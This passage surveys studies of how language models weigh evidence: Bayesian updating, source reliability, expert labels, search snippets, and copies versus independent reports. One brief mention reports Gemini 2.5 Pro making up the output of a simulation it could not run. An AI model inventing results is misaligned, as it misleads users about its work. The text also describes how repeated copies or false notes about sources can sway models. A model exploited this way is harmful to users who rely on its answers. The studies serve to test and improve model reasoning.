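Developers who worry about double counting might tell a model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested a precise version, which told the model to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the rest. The table shows the average squared distance between the models' answers and the exact posterior:

| Model | Correlation 0, no instruction | Correlation 0, with instruction | Correlation 1, no instruction | Correlation 1, with instruction |
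|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case, including at a correlation of zero, where it discards four useful reports out of six. For the six reports in the example above, the correct credence at that correlation is 0.92. Counting only the earliest report from each source gives 0.78, or 0.5 if the single no was its source's earliest report. Both models had been calculating correctly, so following the instruction added its full error to their answers.

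The same instruction helped Haiku when the reports were highly correlated, because it stopped the model from overcounting, but hurt its performance when they were independent. The effect switched from harmful to helpful somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

With independent reports, the rule's answer differed from the prior in 415 cases, and Luna gave the rule's answer in only one. Luna's error still fell, apparently because the instruction moved some of its answers away from the prior and towards the evidence. A developer who checked only whether the models followed the instruction would have misranked them by how much it helped.

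A gentler note did almost no harm. The models were told that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The largest average increase in error for any of the four models was 0.0002, but the decreases were small too. Shao and colleagues recommend testing an instruction before adopting it, by comparing a model's errors with and without it on questions with known answers.

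### Violations of Bayes' rule without reasoning

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that language models with their reasoning switched off generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. The lack of reasoning may explain why the paper seems to reach the opposite conclusion.

One of its tests uses invented classes of protein. The model gets a prior for each class, the distribution of measurements that each class produces, and some experimental results. Each experiment is equivalent to a source with known error rates. In one example with four equally likely classes, a measurement of −1.47 was 29 times as probable for one class as for the next most likely class, and practically impossible for the other two. The correct credence in the leading class was therefore 0.967. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643, as if the likelihood ratio had been only 1.8. With reasoning,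 it gave 0.967.

This is a cleaner comparison than the one between Opus and Haiku, because the model and the problem stayed the same. The wider results show the same pattern. Without reasoning, five models (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Phi-4, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and two versions of Gemma 4) drifted far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. The three that have a reasoning mode came close to it on these problems with that mode turned on. Their remaining errors were arithmetic slips or cut-off answers, and they often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct result.

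Code was necessary only in a harder version of the task, where no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation, but when it could not run it, it made up the output. In one example it assigned 0.847 to a class whose correct probability was 0.261. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

### Do larger models update more coherently?

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) studied models with at most 15 billion parameters that had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They calculated the models' beliefs from the scores assigned to possible continuations, not from stated probabilities.

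In one example, the researchers measured how much more likely a model was to end a sentence about the speaker's favourite author with Jane Austen than with William Shakespeare. They then measured how much more probability the model gave to a remark about preferring "social observers" if the author was Austen rather than Shakespeare. These two figures determine what the model's odds should be after it reads the remark. The researchers compared the predicted change in log-odds with the actual change across 6,460 combinations of this kind.

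The correlation between actual and expected updates rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5. But every model updated too little. For the largest Qwen, the typical change in log-odds was 48% of what it should have been. At that rate, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move a credence of 0.5 to 0.66 instead of 0.8. Part of the shortfall may be statistical, because noise in the estimated likelihoods makes the measured response look weaker than it is.

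This test measures only coherence. The researchers took the likelihoods from the model itself, so a model with mistaken ideas about Austen's readers could still score perfectly. The score is also a correlation, so a model whose updates were always a third of the correct size would score perfectly too. That may be why an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, which measured the size of errors, found no such improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

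### Models that discount what they already believe

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* examines what happens when a model is given a proposed answer to a question it could work out itself. For example, the model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, after reading that a calculator returned 137. Nobody tells the model how reliable the calculator is.

In log-odds form, Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1. The experimenters measured each model's odds between two answers before and after the proposal, and estimated how much weight the earlier log-odds had in the later ones. The weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. At a weight of 0.4, a model that had favoured the answer 127 by 100 to 1 would behave as if it had favoured it by only about 6 to 1, before taking the calculator's answer into account.

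A model could have good reason to appear to discount its prior. If a source tends to make plausible mistakes, a plausible wrong answer from it is weak evidence, like a report naming the notorious suspect. But people seem more likely than calculators to make the mistakes a model rates as plausible, so the discount should be larger when a user proposes the answer. Instead, all nine models discounted their prior more when a tool proposed it. They gave their own odds a weight of 0.00 to 0.44 for a tool's proposal, compared with 0.30 to 0.85 for a user's. Correcting for overconfidence alone can't explain this difference, because that correction should not depend on who made the proposal.

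A second message supporting the same answer added less than the first, whereas for independent sources of known reliability it should add just as much. A Bayesian who suspected a shared error would also discount the second message, so this alone is not a mistake. Most of the models discounted exact repeats much more heavily, which is also sensible. However, later messages counted for more than earlier ones, which order alone does not justify.

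Models also did not always use their ability to check an answer. On a set of logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution when asked to judge them, but adopted all of them when asked to solve the same puzzles with those solutions in the prompt. The other eleven models adopted at least 93% of the faulty solutions. Further tests on physics and biology problems gave the models room to deliberate, but ten of the twelve typically used at most 33 of the 4,096 tokens available. Gemma 4 31B, the exception, adopted 93% of wrong answers on circuit and gene-sequence problems when it had to reply at once, but 45% in its shortest deliberations and 21% in its longest.

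### Why the results differ

The four studies gave models different information and measured different things:

| Study | Numbers the model received | Working before the answer | How researchers measured belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Prior, reliability and correlation | Varied by model | Stated probability |
| *From Prompts to Posteriors*, protein task | Prior and all distributions | On or off | Stated probabilities |
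| Imran and colleagues | None | None | Token probabilities |
| *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, arithmetic task | None about the source | None in the measured odds | Token probabilities |

The results probably conflict mostly because some models could write out their calculations before answering and others couldn't. Token probabilities show which answers a model favors before it has written any calculation, and they violated Bayes' rule in both studies that used them. The method of measuring beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because Luna and the non-reasoning Gemma 4 stated their probabilities in writing and were also far off.

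When models answer without showing their working, they err in different directions. Luna and the models in Imran and colleagues updated too little, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 gave agreeing sources too much weight, and the models in the arithmetic task gave their own prior too little weight. Telling every model to be more cautious, or less, would therefore make some worse.

Performance also depends on the task. The six-report problem has a short exact formula, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could not solve the harder protein problem without code. Both are simpler than the problem an agent faces when it evaluates a claim on an unknown website, because the reliabilities are fixed and the model never has to revise its trust in a source while it updates on the claim.

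Even the strongest models do worse when some of the numbers are withheld. Shao and colleagues repeated 998 of their cases without the garbling rates, and described the correlation only as low, moderate, high or very high. They still gave the models the prior and the 65%. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact posterior in all 998 cases when given the full numbers. Without them, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. In 276 of the 998 cases the evidence cancelled out, so the prior was the correct answer at any correlation.

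These misses come from having to guess the correlation, not from bad arithmetic, because a word such as "low" doesn't specify an exact value. The models guessed fairly well. When the correlation was "moderate", Opus gave three agreeing reports the weight of 1.86 independent ones and Sol gave them 1.71, compared with the correct 1.70.

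## Do language models weigh sources by reliability or by surface signs?

When Shao and colleagues told the strongest models how often each source was right, the models updated almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Web pages seldom state their error rates, so a model has to estimate a source's reliability from its name, its layout and any claim to expertise, and then use that estimate in its answer. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models often fail to use the estimate even when they succeed in making it.

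### News sites that differ in reliability and fame

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with nearly 670,000 trials. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The sites were the 132 described earlier, whose popularity and reliability vary separately. Their reliability scores combined existing ratings.

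An agent that weighs sources sensibly should tend to update more when a more reliable site contradicts it. The rank correlation between the size of the models' updates and the site's reliability was only about 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation with popularity was about 0.07, so popularity accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in the ranks of the updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness. That may be right, but which site contradicted the models made little difference to how much they updated.

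The correlations make the models look slightly worse than they are, because they pool questions whose answers differ greatly in size. An answer of 7,000 leaves room for far larger updates than an answer of 7, whatever the source. A second measure avoids this by comparing pairs of updates on the same question with the same multiplier. It gives the proportion of pairs in which the model moved further for the more reliable site, with ties counted as half. The 13 models scored 0.51 or 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. A score of 0.52 means that the share of pairs in which the model moved further for the more reliable site was only 4 percentage points larger than the share in which it moved further for the less reliable one.

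A model might also ignore the source because it doubts that the site ever made the claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini by changing the wording. One version said that the model had searched the web and verified the site's statement, and another presented the statement as a search result. Neither changed the correlation significantly.

The other models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. GPT-5 was among the newest, so the experiment can't show how the leading models of late 2026 treat real news sites. The newer models tested were no better at favouring reliable sites. GPT-5's correlation with reliability was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o.

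### Misjudging a source and ignoring one's own judgement

A model that gives too little weight to reliable sites may be unable to identify them, or it may identify them but not use that information when it updates. One prompt in the experiment helps distinguish these cases. It included instructions to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and to update more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones.

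The models' ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference scores, so they were somewhat informative but wrong for many outlets. Under this prompt, the size of the models' updates correlated much more strongly with their own ratings (0.46) than with the reference scores (0.089).

Ashkinaze and colleagues note that 0.46 is far below 1 and conclude that the models also substantially fail to apply their ratings. The comparison with 1 is too harsh, because the right size for an update also depends on how far the claim is from the model's first answer. Suppose a model moves 80% of the way towards a trusted site's claim that differs from its first answer by 2, and 20% of the way towards a distrusted site's claim that differs by 50. Its updates are 1.6 and 10, so the less trusted source gets the larger update even though the model has applied its ratings correctly. On the other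 hand, the 0.46 comes from a prompt that told the models to use their ratings, and without that prompt they may not have formed any.

Other prompts had mixed effects. Asking the models whether their original answer had been correct helped them keep correct answers. Asking them to think step by step improved two measures of how well they distinguished true claims from false ones. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating, with the site's reliability as the strength of the evidence, made the models more sensitive to reliability. But it also made them update too much in general, so they gave up more of their correct answers. The prompt seems to have worked partly as a general instruction to change answers.

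### Should a model update more for true claims?

Ashkinaze and colleagues also hold that a model should update more when a claim would bring it closer to the truth. They measure this by correlating the size of each update with the improvement that adopting the claim would bring. The correlations ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Across all trials, models with a wrong first answer moved towards the truth 21.3% of the time and away from it 22.1% of the time.

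This is a questionable rule for an agent. Suppose a model's first answer is 40 and a website gives 80. Whether the truth is 40 or 80, the model sees the same thing, so any rule it follows must produce the same update. It can do better only if it has further knowledge of the answer, for example if it tends to be more confident when it is right. A high score therefore partly measures how much the model knows and how well its confidence matches that knowledge. Consistent with this, models made better updates on the sets of questions where their first answers were already more accurate, and newer models generally improved on this measure without improving on source reliability.

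The design also makes a model less accurate if it defers to normally reliable sites, though doing so would usually make it more accurate on the real web. Only one of the five multipliers gives the true answer, so most of the claims were false, and reliable sites made false claims as often as unreliable ones. This doesn't affect the test of source reliability, because nobody told the models that the normally reliable sites had become untrustworthy. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, respondents rated their agreement with the rule about true claims at an average of 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. They may have been endorsing an outcome they want rather than a procedure a chatbot could follow.

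### Recognising the better source without following it

It is hard to know what a model believes about real outlets, so Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, invented sources and stated their records. In one scenario, one source says that a reference binder is in the upper cabinet and another says that it is in the lower one. One source was right in 7 of 8 earlier checked reports, and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped only the records. In separate conversations, they asked each model which source had the better record and which location had better support.

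By the earlier formula for track records, the next report has a likelihood ratio of 4 if its source has been right 7 times out of 8, and a ratio of 1 if its source has been right 4 times out of 8. If nothing else bears on the question, an agent should have a credence of 0.8 in the location that the better source reports. If it must choose, it should always pick that location, so swapping the sources' records should change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

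The table shows results for 300 controlled scenarios. The last column comes from a separate set of questions, and a negative number there means the model favoured the report that came later in the text.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of the order of the text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | −43.7 |
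| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −0.2 |

All eight models could identify the source with the better record, but several barely used this information. Five smaller models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and two from InternVL3.5, were worse at identifying the better record, and switching which source had it changed their choices by less than 9 points where the effect could be measured. GPT-6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the test, followed the source with the better record every time. This shows that the record decided its choice, but not how much weight the record got, because a model with a credence of 0.51 in the better source's location would have made the same choices as one with 0.8.

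A small effect isn't necessarily a mistake. The scenarios include a trusted record of the situation at 10:00, two hours before the events the sources describe. If a model's prior odds against a binder having moved were above 4 to 1, it could reasonably choose the earlier location whichever source had the better track record. This explanation is less convincing for two of the Qwen models, because an instruction that contained no evidence later changed many of their choices. The eight locally run models also ran with thinking mode off, while the commercial models used their providers' settings, so reasoning may account for some of the gap between the two groups.

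Relying on text order is a clearer shortcut. The order of two paragraphs is not evidence of where the binder is, especially since each report includes the time of the event it describes. Yet reversing the order moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, while swapping the sources' records moved them by 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. They inserted extra text before the final question in all 500 of their scenarios, without adding any new evidence. The last version included a weighting principle, which told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. It also said that repeated reports with one origin should not count separately and that text order alone should not settle the matter. The table shows the effect of swapping the records, in percentage points:

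| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts as a structured record | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured record plus the weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

For the two larger models, repeating the facts near the question helped, and telling the models how to use them helped more. Laying the facts out as a structured record made little difference to this effect. The smallest model never responded to the sources' records. Adding the instruction to the structured record also made Qwen3.5-27B respond less to the time of the events, by 11.8 points. When the scenario included a trusted record that settled the question, all three models answered correctly every time under every version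 of the prompt, so a test using only such scenarios would not have shown these differences.

### "Someone said" and "you learned"

A model often has no information about a source except that it exists. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models discount a statement when an anonymous person makes it. Each item briefly described a scene and gave a hypothesis about it, then added a sentence that human annotators had judged to make the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, a wet street and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The model gave the probability of the hypothesis before and after seeing this sentence.

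Jhang ran 15 combinations of model and settings. With "you learned", probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. With "someone said", they moved less in 13 of the 15 combinations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, which showed no clear difference. Some of the results were:

| Model | Movement, "you learned" (points) | Movement, "someone said" (points) | Wrong-way updates, "you learned" | Wrong-way updates, "someone said" |
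|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |

Jhang makes no claim about how large the discount should be, since the annotators judged only directions. Bayes' rule gives a rough standard. Suppose the extra sentence has a prior probability *u*, and the speaker's statement has a likelihood ratio *L* in its favour. If the statement bears on the hypothesis only through the truth of the sentence, it should produce this fraction of the full update:

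*u*(*L* − 1) / [1 + *u*(*L* − 1)]

For a speaker who is right 90% of the time, *L* is 9. The fraction is then 0.80 if the sentence had a prior of 0.5, and 0.62 if the prior was 0.2. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 79% of its movement and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 86%. These are reasonable discounts for a bystander who describes an ordinary scene and has no obvious reason to lie.

The average combines sentences that strengthened the hypothesis with sentences that weakened it, and the models treated the two differently. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 90% of its movement for strengthening sentences and 67% for weakening ones. Under the formula, this would make sense if the weakening sentences were more surprising. OLMo-2-7B kept only a third of its movement for strengthening sentences and all of it for weakening ones, which is harder to justify.

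The wrong-way updates are more puzzling. As long as *L* is above 1, the fraction above is positive, so doubt about a speaker can shrink an update but can't reverse it. Yet reversals were more common with "someone said" in all seven combinations for which Jhang compares them. Under a rule set before the main tests, Jhang concludes that reported wording affects the direction of movement as well as its size. The evidence is fairly thin. For GPT-6.1 Sol, reversals rose from about 22 to 28 of 240 updates. Models also give somewhat different probabilities when asked the same thing twice, and this variation can more easily reverse an update when the underlying movement is small. A sensible discount combined with noisy answers could therefore produce much of this pattern.

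### Famous names and expert labels

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different source labels. The model had to choose, for example, the story with the higher journalistic standards. The 12 models were mostly small: GPT-4.1 mini and nano, two Llama models, two Phi-4 models, Mistral Nemo, Ministral 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The larger models strongly preferred some sources to others, and their rankings largely agreed.

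A model with a sensible prior could show a strong preference in this test. If two stories differ only in their source labels, a model that rates one outlet's reliability at 0.81 and the other's at 0.80 should choose the first every time. The selection rate shows which source the model ranks higher, but not by how much.

Some of the preferences also depended on the topic, as a good prior should. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons for papers on health and 19% for papers on computer vision. The retailer Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries.

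Other results look more like responses to wording. Models often treated a source differently when it was described as "established in" a certain year than when its equivalent age was given. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in only 53% when given its handle on X. The source is the same in each case, so a judgment about its reliability can't explain these gaps. Impostors could also exploit this sensitivity to wording by choosing a name or address that resembles a trusted one.

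In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues gave the models three real articles about each of 3,855 news events, one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Most of the models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, the choices shifted with them, and right-leaning stories did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. A model that believes a label has some reason to follow it, but the test didn't measure the outlets' accuracy, so it can't show whether the models' ranking was justified. The swapped labels were false, however, and the content of the articles did little to correct the models' first impression.

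*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) offers stronger evidence of a shortcut. It reports tests of 12 models that searched for items on a user's behalf, such as products, hotels or research papers. The models chose an item from a preferred source about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source. They almost never made the opposite mistake. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and putting a preferred source's label on an item made models choose it more often.

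One explanation in the paper is that models learn the shortcut in training. If a model is rewarded for choosing better items, and those items often come from one site, it can learn to choose the site instead of checking the requirements. The other explanation is that the preference works more like a sensible prior, since models also relied on preconceptions about a source when information about an item was missing. Supplying that information reduced the preference, as we would expect if the models had been using reputation to fill the gap.

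A claim of expertise is an even simpler label. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions, and told them that one to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. That answer was right half the time, whatever the label. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had unanimously given it:

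| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The label carried no information in this experiment, but nobody told the models that, and experts are usually right more often than friends in other settings. The effect also isn't obviously too large. When nine experts gave the wrong answer on reading comprehension, Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds shifted towards it by 7.97. The shift was 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. If the model treated the nine answers as independent, these shifts would be appropriate for experts who are right 71% of the time, language models 60% and friends 56%. Nine independent experts who were each right 80% of the time would justify a larger shift, of about 12.5.

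The weight Llama gives the word "expert" therefore looks like a moderate prior. It becomes a weakness when a user or a web page can use the word without showing any expertise. The experiment didn't include sources' track records, so it can't show whether the models would stop deferring to experts who kept making mistakes. Schuster and colleagues, whose work Jhang cites, similarly found that models prefer institutions to individuals and social media.

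### Answers from search snippets

A model can judge a page's evidence only if it reads the page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied how often search systems do so. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among their models, so that a model relying on its memory or on an old page would give an outdated answer. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna searched once and opened none of the 18 results. It cited PayPal's own website to confirm that Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

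In that example, the site was an excellent source on the question, but the page was out of date. Checking the date might have revealed the problem, whereas assigning a single level of trust to the whole site would not have.

With its normal web search, Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results, without opening a page, in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. This fell to 9.9% when the researchers gave it a fixed list of ten results and their own tools for opening pages, so how much a model reads can depend heavily on the system around it. Given the same kind of list, gpt-oss-120b opened no page in 2.6% of cases, GLM-5.3-Flash in 13.4%, Gemma 4 31B in 64.6% and Qwen3-8B in 76.0%.

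Across all the models tested with fixed lists, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. For sports facts, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%. Stopping at the extract is often a reasonable way to save time, since most of these answers were still correct. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the benefit of reading pages, because some of the models that opened the fewest, such as Qwen3-8B, were less accurate in general.

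In a more direct test, the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the page itself, it endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims, and it had opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It endorsed none when the page was in the prompt. The count for gpt-oss-20b fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it still made about half as many errors even when the prompt contained the correct answer.

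## Do language models distinguish copies from independent confirmation?

A language model can read a page in full without detecting that the next three search results copied it. Nearly a fifth of the news articles that Metales and colleagues searched had a near-copy at another outlet. If a model can't tell copies from separate investigations, anyone can make it more confident in a claim by publishing the claim several times.

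### Repeated text or more sources?

Schuster, Gautam and Markert used invented facts in *Whose Facts Win?* so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. Each description was a small table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, named person or social media user, such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model then had to choose between the two versions of the detail.

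They tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added the sources. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers and then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. This preference could be a sensible prior, since the prompt gave no track records for the sources.

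The researchers then put a government agency on one side and social media users on the other, and gave the users' answer extra support in three ways:

| Support for the users' answer | Sources | Times the table appears | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

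Two users with a table each had more than five times as much effect as two users sharing one. One user whose table appeared twice had nearly as much effect as two users with a table each. So all 13 models abandoned the government's answer mainly because the text was repeated, not because of the number of sources. A Bayesian would ignore the same user's second table and give two users the same weight whether they shared a table or had one each.

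The models usually preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available", but they usually preferred the unsourced table when it appeared twice. These results come from the probabilities of the answer tokens, so the models could not reason about which source made each claim before answering.

### Reprints from different outlets

Metales and colleagues gave four models short news reports about invented people, from invented outlets, and asked whether the claim in each report was true or false. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only evidence.

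| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, note that they share a source | Three copies, table of their origins | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% | 42% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 49% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

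A model that counted copies as one source would accept claims about as often after three copies as after one report. For Llama and phi4, these two rates differ greatly. A true-or-false answer can exaggerate a small change in belief, but even when phi4 could also answer "unsure", it called 33% of the false claims true after one report and 96% after three copies.

Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it seems to have been responding to the different outlet names. Phi4 responded to both the repetition and the outlet names. Neither model changed its answers significantly when told in a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Both models accepted the claims less often with ten copies than with three. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but this explains only part of its drop.

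Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted slightly more claims after three copies than after one report, but the difference was not statistically significant. With the note, it accepted none. That is an overreaction, because one wire story should count as one report, and Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report. With the note, it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Pro may have taken the note as a warning, but a plain table giving the same wire-story number for each report had almost the same effect. When "unsure" was an option, Pro chose it for every claim that came with the note, which is easier to defend than rejecting them.

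Metales and colleagues also tried misleading notes. Telling the models that copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance for any of them. But telling Pro that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story cut its acceptance from 100% to 36%. Someone could therefore make Pro less likely to accept true news by falsely describing independent reports as copies.

Pro was more willing to accept three different wordings than three identical copies. Different wording does not show that reporters worked separately, because a language model can easily reword one article several times. When the outlets were Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented ones, the acceptance rate for identical copies fell from 76% to 50% for Pro and from 90% to 55% for phi4. The models may have treated identical text from three rival news organisations as suspicious, which would mean they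 can detect some signs of copying without a note.

### Several papers from one clinical trial

Reports can share an origin without sharing any text. A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report, a safety analysis and a long-term follow-up. Each may add useful detail, but all the data come from the same trial, so a second paper is not an independent replication.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish repeated reports of the same study from independent evidence. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. In one task, the model saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE, a later analysis of STRIVE, and a report of a separate trial, ARISE. It had to pick which of the last two papers was independent of the first. In another task, in a new conversation, it saw the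 main STRIVE report with only one of the other papers and had to assess the combined evidence, including whether the added paper was independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 30 attempts, ten for each of three medical claims. But when it assessed the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. By contrast, across nine claims, it responded correctly all 45 times when the added item was a literal duplicate or there was no new evidence.

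The 15 errors cover only three claims, which GPT-5.5 saw five times each, so they don't show how often this would happen in medicine generally. The test also measured a label rather than a credence, so GPT-5.5 may use "independent corroboration" loosely without becoming much more confident in the claim. Still, it applied the distinction correctly when asked about independence but not when asked about the evidence as a whole. The models that identified the source with the better track record but didn't follow it had a similar problem.

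The four smaller models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B also picked the independent trial every time and then gave the related paper too much credit, for both claims on which it produced usable assessments. Ministral 3 8B did the same for one claim. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B picked the right trial only half the time, which is the score a model would get by always choosing the option in the same position.

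Krishna and colleagues then added study identifiers to the prompt and told the models to combine papers by trial. On two further claims, GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 out of 5 to 0 out of 5, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Qwen and Gemma still made the error in every attempt. Ministral's errors fell from 5 out of 5 to 0 out of 5 on the one claim where its answers were usable.

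### How software divides up documents

A search system often splits long pages into passages before a model reads them, so one page can look like several sources. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured the effect of this splitting. They presented the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words.

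Splitting the document raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B. Merging passages from four sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points.

Some of this effect may come from the extra headings and labels that four records need. In a stricter comparison, every prompt had six slots and the same length, and only the number of slots containing the text changed. The effect was still positive in all 16 comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 13.3 points. The prompts also didn't say which records shared a source, so a model could reasonably take four numbered records for four sources. In that case the mistake is in the software that prepares the prompt, which discarded information the model needs.

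To imitate a marketing campaign, Liu and colleagues also wrote four texts in different genres from one brief about a fictional product, so the texts shared an origin without being copies. Spreading them over four slots instead of one raised the probability of the answer they supported by 27 points for Phi-4-mini, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 10 for Qwen3-4B, but lowered it by 4 for Mistral-7B.

Averages like these can hide large effects of order. For four texts based on separate product tests, Qwen3-8B gave separate slots 4 points less support than a single slot on average, but 41 points more in one order and 50 points less in the reverse order. Correcting every model by the same amount would therefore make some answers worse.

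### Do larger models do better?

Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, at least among open-weight models. Repetition reversed the preferences of all 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?*, including those with 70 and 72 billion parameters. When Liu and colleagues added four copies of a text, the probability of the answer it supported rose by 9 to 49 points in their four smaller models and by 31 to 52 points in two models with about 14 billion parameters.

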